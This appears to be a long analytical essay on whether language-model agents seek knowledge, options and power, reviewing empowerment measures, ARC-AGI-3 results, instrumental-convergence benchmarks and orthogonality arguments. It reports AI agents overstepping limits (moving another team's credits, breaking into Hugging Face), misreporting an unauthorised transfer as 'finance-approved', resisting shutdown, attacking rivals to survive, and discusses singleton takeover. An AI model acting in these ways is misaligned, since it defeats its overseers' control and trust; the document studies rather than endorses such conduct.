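The agents that collected surplus keys were small networks trained from scratch in simulated mazes. Language-model agents browse websites, write code and operate other software by reading and writing text. They first learn from a large record of human behaviour, which includes people saving money, asking questions and trying to keep their jobs. When such an agent keeps its options open or looks something up, it may be planning, repeating a trained habit or imitating what people do.

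### Estimating influence from transcripts

Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner, in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, wanted to measure how capable an agent is without relying on hand-written tasks. They use effective empowerment, which depends on how the agent actually behaves. Suppose the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and let $s_*$ be its state a random number of steps later, with distant steps less likely. Then

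$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(s_* \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s_* \mid s_t)}\right]$$

This score is mutual information, as in the example of the switch and the lamp. Suppose an agent clicks each of two links half the time, and the links lead to separate parts of a website. Knowing which link it clicked doubles the probability we can assign to its later location, so the score is one bit. If both links lead to the same page, or the agent always clicks the same link, the score is zero.

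In a small grid, one can estimate these probabilities by counting, but this fails with text because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" look like different states. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, uses a pretrained language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then trains networks that are given the present observation to pick out the real later observation from a batch of decoys taken from other runs. The networks do this once with the agent's action as an extra clue and once without it. EELMA estimates empowerment as the average difference between the two scores for the real observation.

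Song and colleagues tested EELMA on a grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. Its estimates ranked states in nearly the same order as direct counting, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 (1 would mean identical order). When a language model reworded the descriptions of the grid, direct counting was off by 0.30 bits on average and EELMA by 0.05.

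In these games, changes that raised empowerment also tended to raise task reward. When the agent didn't reason step by step before each move, empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent see its last three responses raised empowerment from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

The results are less consistent in WebArena, a benchmark of mock websites. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four sites. On three of them, the rank correlation between empowerment and task reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, though each correlation was based on only four models. The shopping site showed no clear relation, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than finding the right page. Across all 16 pairs of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, compared with at most 0.16 for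 simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited.

Which model ranks as more capable also depends on how capability is measured. Task reward here was discounted, so solutions that took more steps counted for less. GPT-4o had more empowerment and more discounted reward than o3 on all four sites, but o3 completed a larger share of the tasks on three of them.

### Control that doesn't help

Song and colleagues also report two cases in which an agent's empowerment was a misleading guide to its performance. On the mock Reddit site, about 40 per cent of Qwen's runs left for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Reaching many more places raised the agent's estimated empowerment, but its task reward stayed poor. The other case comes from τ-bench, a customer-service test in which agents call software tools. In the airline tasks, larger Qwen models had more empowerment and more reward.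 In the retail tasks, where all the models passed only 3 to 7 per cent of the time, the smallest models had the most empowerment. They kept making up invalid tool calls, each of which produced a different error message, so their actions had a large effect on what they saw next but didn't help them complete the task.

The theoretical argument for the measure assumes this problem away. For a very patient agent, the paper gives a minimum return $J$, averaged over possible goals and including a bonus for randomness in the agent's actions:

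$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

Here $e$ is Euler's number, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the agent favours actions with higher returns. Quadrupling empowerment doubles the guaranteed minimum. The proof requires that the agent can reach every state and that rewards are spread uniformly over states, so that an error message is as likely to be worth something as a completed refund. The second condition doesn't hold in a shop, where almost all the value lies in a few outcomes.

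EELMA measures how much an agent can influence, so even a perfect correlation would not show what the agent wants. The researchers supplied the goals, and EELMA does not take them as input. An obedient agent that clicks different links for different goals gets a high score because its actions vary and have distinct results. An agent that ignored its instructions and pursued a fixed goal of its own might take the same action every time it reached a given page. It would then score close to zero, even if it pursued that goal well.

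Song and colleagues' login experiment can be misread in the same way. Agents had to find a username and password before they could use a shop's administration pages. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 runs, and valid entries had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.) The estimate is useful for spotting moments when an agent gains access to something. But the assigned task required logging in, so an agent that didn't value access for its own sake would have logged in too.

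### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests exploration more directly. It consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score in the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, at 0.37 per cent. A revision in April listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50 per cent. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and this one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning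 between requests and condenses long conversations.

Some press reports compare the 99.9 per cent figure with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large gain.

OpenAI has disclosed little that would connect these scores with curiosity rewards. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. That description fits training with or without a novelty bonus, so the scores can't show whether a model needs such a reward to become a good explorer. But they make it hard to deny that training on human text followed by reinforcement learning can produce a good explorer.

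The gap between the harnesses is more informative, because the same trained model took both tests. Any goals that training gave Astra were the same when it scored 62.7 per cent as when it scored 99.9. The difference came from how much of its earlier thinking the model could still use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retaining reasoning and condensing the context could triple GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. This fits Gwern's condition that exploring is worthwhile only if the agent remembers what it learned, and the bandit experiments in which agents with longer memories did better.

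ARC Prize also counted actions and found that, with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisation had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even when they won. An agent that sought novelty for its own sake would have had reason to spend extra actions on each new mechanism, so the low counts are weak evidence that Astra explored only as far as winning required. The evidence is weak because a model can learn to use few actions in games and still collect unneeded information elsewhere. ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

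### Does reinforcement learning make instrumental behaviour more common?

Reinforcement learning trains a model to get results, so it might strengthen convergent drives. The clearest test is to compare copies of one model from several points in its training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) did this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from successive stages.

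The model first learned to imitate good answers, then from comparisons between better and worse ones. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. At each stage, Alparslan and colleagues gave the model the 76 tasks of InstrumentalEval, a benchmark by He and colleagues (2025) that covers evading shutdown, self-copying, deception and similar behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed the behaviour the task tested for, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same responses as a check.

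| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 88.2% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe instrumental responses rising early in reinforcement learning and then falling. The evidence for the fall is stronger. Between the end of imitation and the final model, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental responses and only 3 started. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. Most of the rise, however, came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is only six tasks above the preceding stage, and the judges disagreed on nearly half the responses at that step.

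There are also reasons to doubt that the scores measure a drive. Some prompts are leading. One asks the model to include steps "that humans may not immediately notice" in its plan for a climate conference. Alparslan and colleagues found that such framing explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in scores, but their test could detect only simple patterns. They also limited responses to 1,024 tokens. If the model's reasoning grew longer during training, more of the later answers may have hit the limit before reaching a plan.

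The result is still evidence against the simple rule that more reinforcement learning produces more instrumental behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that gathering resources or avoiding shutdown does little to help a model answer a maths problem correctly. Training on long business tasks might have a different effect, as Turner's argument about the tasks people set would predict.

### What happens when the shortcut is useless

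InstrumentalEval scores what a model writes about a scenario. Other researchers give agents real tools in an isolated computer system and record what they do. *SysAdmin* (2026), from Propensity Labs, had leading models work as system administrators and estimated that each sought power in between 0 and about 5 per cent of cases. When the researchers told models to seek power, the test detected it every time, so the low rates don't simply mean that the test couldn't detect power-seeking.

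Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, designed their test to separate possible causes. Each of seven office-like tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running on a tight budget. It could scale the service down and request more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers ran ten models three times on each task under each of eight sets of circumstances, for a total of 1,680 runs.

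Agents took the shortcut in 5.1 per cent of runs. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 4 runs in 210 to 37. In the blocked version of the budget task, one model moved 500 credits from another team, but GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

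The most informative comparison is between two versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut but it helped with the task in only one. Agents took it in about 17 of 210 runs when it helped and about 1 of 210 when it didn't, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. An agent that wanted credits or access for their own sake would have had the same reason to take them in both versions. They were almost never taken when they didn't help, which suggests that in these tasks the agents sought credits and access mostly as a means to completing the task.

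*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from the UK AI Security Institute, found less sensitivity to usefulness. The study used 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 scenarios. In one scenario, an AI assistant that filtered a chief executive's messages could hide a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. The researchers independently varied 12 features of the scenarios. Six were strategic features, which should matter to an agent that calculates consequences. These included whether the AI was threatened and whether the forbidden act would work. The other six included general instructions, irrelevant text and the date.

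The two groups explained about equal amounts of the behaviour, and the strategic group didn't clearly matter more or less in more capable models. Whether the act would work had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the models' misbehaviour, but note that their scenarios conveyed whether the act would work more subtly than they conveyed threats or conflicts, so the models may have missed it. That could explain the difference from *Instrumental Choices*, where the agents could inspect the tools and discover what the shortcut did.

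### Why the rates are hard to interpret

Small changes in wording can affect an agent's behaviour more than any stable tendency does. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents in a simulated world were running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt described the situation as a game. These percentages are consistent with just six trials per condition, and three other OpenAI models never attacked in either condition. GPT-4o's behaviour might reflect a wish to survive or familiarity with survival stories.

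*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, discusses reports that models altered a chessboard file to beat a stronger opponent, or overwrote a shutdown command while working through maths problems. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a later analysis that attributes much of the shutdown behaviour to ambiguous instructions. A model told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown has to decide which instruction takes priority, and it could choose to finish the problems without fearing being switched off.

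Researchers can also create the pattern they are looking for. Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no misbehaviour in their first scenarios, so they adjusted them until some appeared. Suppose a team starts with a threat to shut the model down and keeps rewriting the scenario until the model misbehaves. If the team then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall, partly because the team tuned every other detail with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing each adjustment on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. Their scenarios still favour misbehaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in everyday use.

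### Means or end?

None of these studies directly tests whether a language model values information for its own sake, and observing behaviour alone would not settle it. Suppose two agents can each read a log file, with a penalty of 1 for doing so. The first thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the file contains something worth 40 to its task, so it values reading the file at 2. The second expects no help from the file but values reading anything new at 2. Both agents read the file because 2 exceeds the penalty.

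A tester can try to tell the task-driven agent from the curious one by announcing that the file has nothing to do with the task. But if the task-driven agent thinks there is even a 3 per cent chance that the announcement is wrong and the file useful, reading is still worth 1.2 and it will keep reading. The tester therefore has to know what the agent believes to interpret its choice. Raising the penalty for reading to 1.5 helps, because this agent then stops and the curious one doesn't. But a task-driven agent that trusted the tester slightly less would still keep reading, and the tester couldn't tell it from the curious one.

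Language models make this harder because they may suspect that they are being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but an agent can suspect a test without writing that it does. Järviniemi and colleagues found high rates of suspicion in the Claude 4.5 models. Researchers also cannot simply trust a model's explanation of its actions. In *Instrumental Choices*, one Gemini model described a transfer it had made without authorisation as "finance-approved".

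The same ambiguity applies outside the laboratory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to want to understand how they were scored. That knowledge would help an agent that wants a high score, so curiosity isn't needed to explain the interest. Curiosity is still possible, since training that rewards finding out how tasks work could make doing so a habit or a goal in itself.

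Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that researchers need explicit models of what a language model believes about its situation and which outcomes it is acting towards, and that their study does not provide them. Measuring activity inside the network might eventually provide some of this.

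## Whether the advantage makes goals and capability correlated

If a drive for knowledge or options makes some agents more capable, it should be more common among capable agents than among weak ones. That correlation could exist across a population even if any goal can be combined with any level of capability. Similarly, any vehicle can be red, and red paint need cost no more than white, but sports cars could still be red more often than delivery vans because of who buys them.

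People use the orthogonality thesis to make three claims about goals and intelligence.

| Claim | What it means | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Some agent could combine high intelligence with more or less any final goal | An ordinary goal that no intelligent agent could have |
| No extra cost | That agent need be no harder to build than its goal is to pursue | A tractable goal that handicaps every agent that has it |
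| Independence | Among agents that exist, knowing how capable one is gives no information about its goals | A goal that is more common among capable agents |

Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any goal, and Yudkowsky's strong form adds that the combination involves no extra difficulty. Neither claim implies that goals and capability are independent, though the terminology can suggest it, because statisticians often call uncorrelated variables orthogonal and Bostrom writes that artificial minds "can freely vary" along his two axes. He is describing possible minds and makes no claim about how many of each kind exist.

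The philosopher Stuart Armstrong begins *General Purpose Intelligence* with an observation that suggests goals vary somewhat independently of intelligence: great scientists have differed widely in their politics and ethics, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton. He then sets aside whether intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense" and defends a claim about which agents can exist. He argues that anyone who denies this claim has to believe there is some goal for which a human society with a million years and huge resources could not design an efficient agent. In a note on the online version, he says he is arguing against the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality. Showing that an exception is possible is enough to refute the claim that such an AI must do so.

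A superintelligence could have a goal that is bad for humans, but that doesn't make such a goal likely. Some people argue that it is almost certain because nearly all possible goals are bad for humans. This assumes the goal is drawn at random from all possible goals, whereas Armstrong expects the builders of the first AIs to aim for a narrow range of goals. A bad goal wouldn't be almost certain even if goals and intelligence were statistically independent. For example, if 90 per cent of agents at every level of intelligence cared about people, the two would be independent, and 90 per cent of superintelligences would care about people.

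### A capability bar

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate agents, 100 of which value knowledge for its own sake, and keeps only the agents that pass a capability test. If 30 per cent of the agents with this drive pass and 10 per cent of the others do, the developer keeps 30 agents with the drive and 90 without it, so the share with the drive rises from 10 to 25 per cent. If both groups passed at the same rate, the share would stay at 10 per cent.

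In general, if $q$ is the share with the drive before the test, $q'$ the share afterwards, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ the pass rates with and without the drive, then

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

Here the odds that an agent has the drive rise from 1:9 among all candidates to 1:3 among those that pass. The drive triples an agent's chance of passing, but three quarters of the agents that pass don't have it. Across all 1,000 candidates, the correlation between having the drive and passing is only about 0.18.

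The result depends on which candidates the developer starts with. If training on human writing gave every language model a drive to seek new information, all the capable agents would have the drive, but it would be uncorrelated with capability because the weak agents would have it too. If only 1 in 1,000 candidates had it, then at the same pass rates, about 3 in 1,000 of the agents that passed would have it. Developers also select for traits other than capability. If they added a safety test that agents with the drive passed only a third as often as the others, the share with the drive would return to the original 10 per cent.

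The height of the bar matters too. Suppose capability scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the drive raises the average score from 0 to 0.5. If 10 per cent of candidates have the drive, the results are as follows.

| Score needed to pass | Pass rate without the drive | Pass rate with it | Share of passing agents that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 17.8% |
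| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 24.6% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 33.8% |

A higher bar strengthens the pattern only because we assumed that the drive helps the best agents as much as the rest. The simulated bird that hunted for worms got no benefit from a curiosity reward once it could plan far enough ahead. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 candidates plan badly and 200 plan well, and that a tenth of each group has the drive. On an easy test, bad planners pass 30 per cent of the time with the drive and 10 per cent without it, while good planners pass 90 per cent of the time either way. About 15 per cent of the agents that pass have the drive. On a hard test, only good planners can pass, and half of them do, with or without the drive. The higher bar then removes the pattern, because 10 per cent of the agents that pass have the drive, the same share as among all the candidates.

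If the drive helps only because agents are bounded, its correlation with capability should weaken as agents get better at planning relative to the difficulty of their tasks. But if people give better agents harder problems, the agents may stay as bounded as before.

Selection can also leave a drive common after it stops being useful. Suppose developers build each new generation by copying the agents that passed, including their goals. Three rounds at the original pass rates raise the drive's share from 10 per cent to 25, 50 and then 75. If the next generation plans well enough not to need the drive, its share stays at 75 per cent unless having it makes agents less likely to pass. Even if agents with the drive then passed only 80 per cent as often as the others, the share would take 15 more rounds to fall below 10 per cent.

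Studying only successful agents may make unrelated traits look correlated. Suppose a tenth of 1,000 candidates have a curiosity drive and a tenth plan well. If the two traits are independent, 10 candidates have both. If candidates need at least one of the traits to pass, and either is enough, 190 pass. Only 10 of the 100 curious agents that pass plan well, while all 90 of the others do. Curiosity would therefore seem to go with bad planning, although the two were unrelated among the candidates.

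### Correlations with other causes

Capable agents might score higher on a measure of option-seeking without wanting options. Suppose an agent with no interest in options is told to go to one of four rooms, chosen at random. If it always reaches the right room, its destination gives 2 bits of information about the instruction. If it reaches the right room 40 per cent of the time and each wrong one 20 per cent of the time, its destination gives only about 0.08 bits. If we count the instructions as skills, these figures are the agent's effective empowerment. The better agent has more of it only because it follows instructions better.

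The link between empowerment and task reward in language-model agents could have the same explanation. A better test would be to train two sets of agents that differ only in the drive, then give each set a choice between more options and more task reward.

The definition of capability can cause a similar problem. Armstrong calls an AI intelligent if it can achieve its goals in varied and general situations, which leaves open what those goals are. Many tests instead average an agent's scores on tasks that someone else has chosen. Suppose a specialist succeeds every time at the one task it cares about and 20 per cent of the time at nine others, while a generalist succeeds 60 per cent of the time at all ten. The specialist averages 28 per cent and the generalist 60, though the specialist is far better at the one task it cares about.

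A test that averages scores over many goals measures something close to POWER, so agents that keep their options open will tend to do well on it partly because of how it defines success. To learn about orthogonality, a tester would have to score agents on their own goals or give them a reason to do the other tasks, as the aliens did when they paid people for paperclips.

A survey might also record how developers trained each agent instead of the agent's goals. Suppose developers used a curiosity bonus on 60 per cent of their most capable agents and 20 per cent of their least capable. If one in ten of the agents trained with the bonus remained curious, 6 per cent of the most capable agents and 2 per cent of the least capable would have lasting curiosity. If none did, as may happen when designers train a separate policy that ignores the bonus, goals and capability could be uncorrelated. Well-funded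 teams might also use more bonuses and more computing power, and the computing power could then explain the difference in capability.

The bonus may even give the AI a different goal from the one it was meant to encourage. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander imagines a developer who rewards an AI whenever it seems curious. The AI might become curious only about things that already exist. It would do well in training, but might later want to stop people from having children because they would add complications that didn't interest it.

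### Land and Taylor

In a passage quoted in Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), the philosopher Nick Land claims that the convergent drives Omohundro described, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources, "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating an instrumental one. On this view, these drives are the real ends of any intelligence, and a fixed goal added from outside, such as making paperclips, would be unnatural.

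Pollack accepts that Land may be right about nature. Evolution could have given people love and loyalty because these helped them pass on their genes. But he replies that if there is no higher purpose, he is free to prefer human happiness to the growth of intelligence. He also thinks Land can't know that nothing outside nature sets purposes.

Even if Land's premise is true, it doesn't support his conclusion. A taste for sweet food probably began as a means of getting energy, and many people now enjoy sweets for their own sake, but that taste isn't on Omohundro's list. If evolution makes final goals by exaggerating useful means, it can produce a great variety of goals. A designer can also train an agent to pursue something that was never useful to any organism.

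Land also makes an argument he calls the will to think. He imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would greatly increase his intelligence but might change his values in ways he could not foresee. Land argues that refusing the pill would mean trusting something else more than intelligence to decide what to do.

An agent that only wanted paperclips would not value intelligence for its own sake, but it might still take the pill. If the pill would let it make 100 times as many paperclips, with a 50 per cent chance of destroying its interest in them, its expected output would be 50 times as high. After ten such pills, though, the chance that it had kept its goal would be about 1 in 1,000. An agent could therefore lose its goal through a series of upgrades that each made sense by that goal's standard, unless it found a safer way to improve itself. This would link intelligence to goals, but it gives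 no reason to expect the new goals to be the ones Land predicts.

Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis allows for this kind of change. She denies both that goals are independent of intelligence and that greater intelligence makes all goals converge. As *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) summarizes her view, agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. An agent describes what it wants using concepts that change as it learns.

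For example, an agent that wants paperclips may come to understand the world as fields and particles. It then has to decide whether a clip counts if it is too small to hold paper or exists only in a simulation. Its old goal may not determine the answer, so two agents that started with the same goal could decide differently. Taylor also argues that consistent preferences take a lot of computation, so intelligent agents should tend to have more consistent ones.

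These are good reasons to doubt strict independence. A defender of Bostrom could accept most of them, since preferences can be consistent whatever they are about. Taylor's examples also don't show how much a goal would change. For example, an agent that has changed its mind about tiny clips may still fill a planet with them.

### Would selection favour a love of intelligence?

"No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure" goes further than Taylor by predicting the direction of the change. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible and that intelligence doesn't make an agent kind. But it argues that where agents compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence and options for their own sake will have a systematic advantage, so the winners will increasingly pursue intelligence itself.

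The argument depends on the disadvantages of having a narrow goal. The paperclip maker has to keep translating between its latest physics and an everyday idea of bent wire. It has to stay devoted to paperclips even after learning that it wants them only because of an accident of training. It must also refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but weaken its goal, and defend itself against rivals without these burdens.

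*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants Yudkowsky's point that a paperclip maker could do science now and make paperclips later, without valuing knowledge for its own sake. But it argues that long competition also tests whether an agent's motives survive new ideas and self-modification, so an agent that behaves well for now may not last.

How much this matters depends on how much a narrow goal slows an agent's growth and how long the competition lasts. If the goal slowed growth by about 1 per cent a year relative to a rival that starts at the same size, the rival would be about 20,000 times as large after 1,000 years. But the slowdown could be far smaller, because an agent that has put off making paperclips until it has won doesn't need to consult its definition of a paperclip every day. An agent that loves intelligence for its own sake may also be slowed by its goal, for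 example if it works on beautiful mathematics while its rival builds power stations. Selection favours whatever helps an agent survive and spread, which isn't necessarily a love of thinking.

One reader of the essay gave ants as an example of great success without much intelligence. The reader suggested that huge numbers of simple agents might beat a few very intelligent ones if the simple agents could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful mechanisms from each other. The reply was that ants aren't competing with people to run the world, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. That may be true of ants, but it is less convincing for the reader's imagined agents, which would change far more quickly.

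Other commenters objected that the orthogonality thesis was never about competition. They read even the strong form as a claim about what someone who understood intelligence could design from scratch, and thought it obvious that competition would make some goals more common than others. Their reading fits Yudkowsky's wording. The essay therefore argues mainly against the claim that goals and capability are independent, and it doesn't need to refute the strong form to do that.

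The essay's evidence from people is fairly weak. It argues that goals become more general as intelligence increases, and gives the example of a desire to explore the next valley that has grown into cosmology. But people also use their intelligence to make better sweets, and the essay itself says that they "remain embarrassingly mammalian".

It lists results that would count against it: capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, self-modifying systems that protect arbitrary goals, and agents optimising for intelligence that regularly lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments.

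### An early winner

Selection requires competition, and an agent with a narrow goal might eliminate its rivals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this possibility the real crux. If the agent quickly became a *singleton*, a single agent with so much control that nobody can challenge it, it could keep its narrow goal because no competitor would be left to exploit the disadvantage.

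A small growth advantage doesn't help an agent that loses before the advantage has time to add up. Suppose a paperclip maker is already about 1,000 times as large as a rival that values intelligence, and the rival grows 1 per cent a year faster. The rival would need almost 700 years to catch up. If both were doubling in size every year, they would run out of matter long before then.

The essay's reply is that a singleton still faces hard problems. It must repair itself, watch for new threats and keep its own descendants under control, and greater intelligence helps with all three. The essay also argues that an agent reflective enough to conquer the world would probably notice that its goal was an accident of training.

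The first reply shows that a singleton would need intelligence, but the singleton could value intelligence purely as a means, as the paperclip maker did before it won. Noticing where a goal came from also doesn't make an agent abandon it. Most people who know that evolution gave them their love for their children go on loving them. Lock-in isn't certain, because competition might come back if a singleton's descendants or parts began to act independently. But the selection argument is only as strong as the assumption that competition lasts.

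### Curiosity and concern for people

Suppose all these doubts proved mistaken and every highly capable agent valued knowledge for its own sake. That would reveal very little about the rest of its goals, because a drive for knowledge can sit beside any other goal. For some weight $w$ above zero, an agent could pursue

$$U + w \times \text{information gain}$$

where $U$ measures human welfare, or the number of paperclips. In the example with the capability bar, if half the agents cared about people, whether or not they had the drive, then half of those that passed would care about people too. The share with the drive would have more than doubled without making the selected agents any kinder. "No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure" likewise expects a superintelligence that pursued intelligence to be possibly quite indifferent to human survival.

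Elon Musk has argued that the right kind of curiosity would protect people. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he proposed building a "maximally curious" AI that would try to understand the universe. He expected such an AI to favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming in a moral code because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good might become the opposite.

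In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Alexander is sympathetic to the plan and shares the worry about giving an AI one group's values. But he points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might learn more by scanning people and running simulations than by leaving their societies intact. Once it understood people well enough, it might prefer to study something else.

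Musk does have a point about the short term. Suppose an AI could learn 100 units of information by watching a community live normally, and another 20 by dissecting its members. It could get all 120 only by watching first, since dissecting them would end the chance to watch. But this only delays the dissection. Once the AI has nearly finished watching, the remaining 20 units give it a reason to start dissecting, and an AI that discounted later rewards, or needed the space for another experiment, might not wait that long.

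The result also depends on what the AI finds interesting. Alexander suggests that by some formal definitions of complexity, random noise is more complex than people, so an AI that used such a definition might eventually replace people with noise. This is the noisy-television problem on a larger scale. A reward for information gain would avoid it, but would give the AI no reason to keep people alive once it had learned what it could from them.

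Alexander adds that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI a chosen goal, including curiosity. For now, he would prefer an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be as curious as possible and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people, whereas an AI whose only goal was to learn would have no reason to obey.
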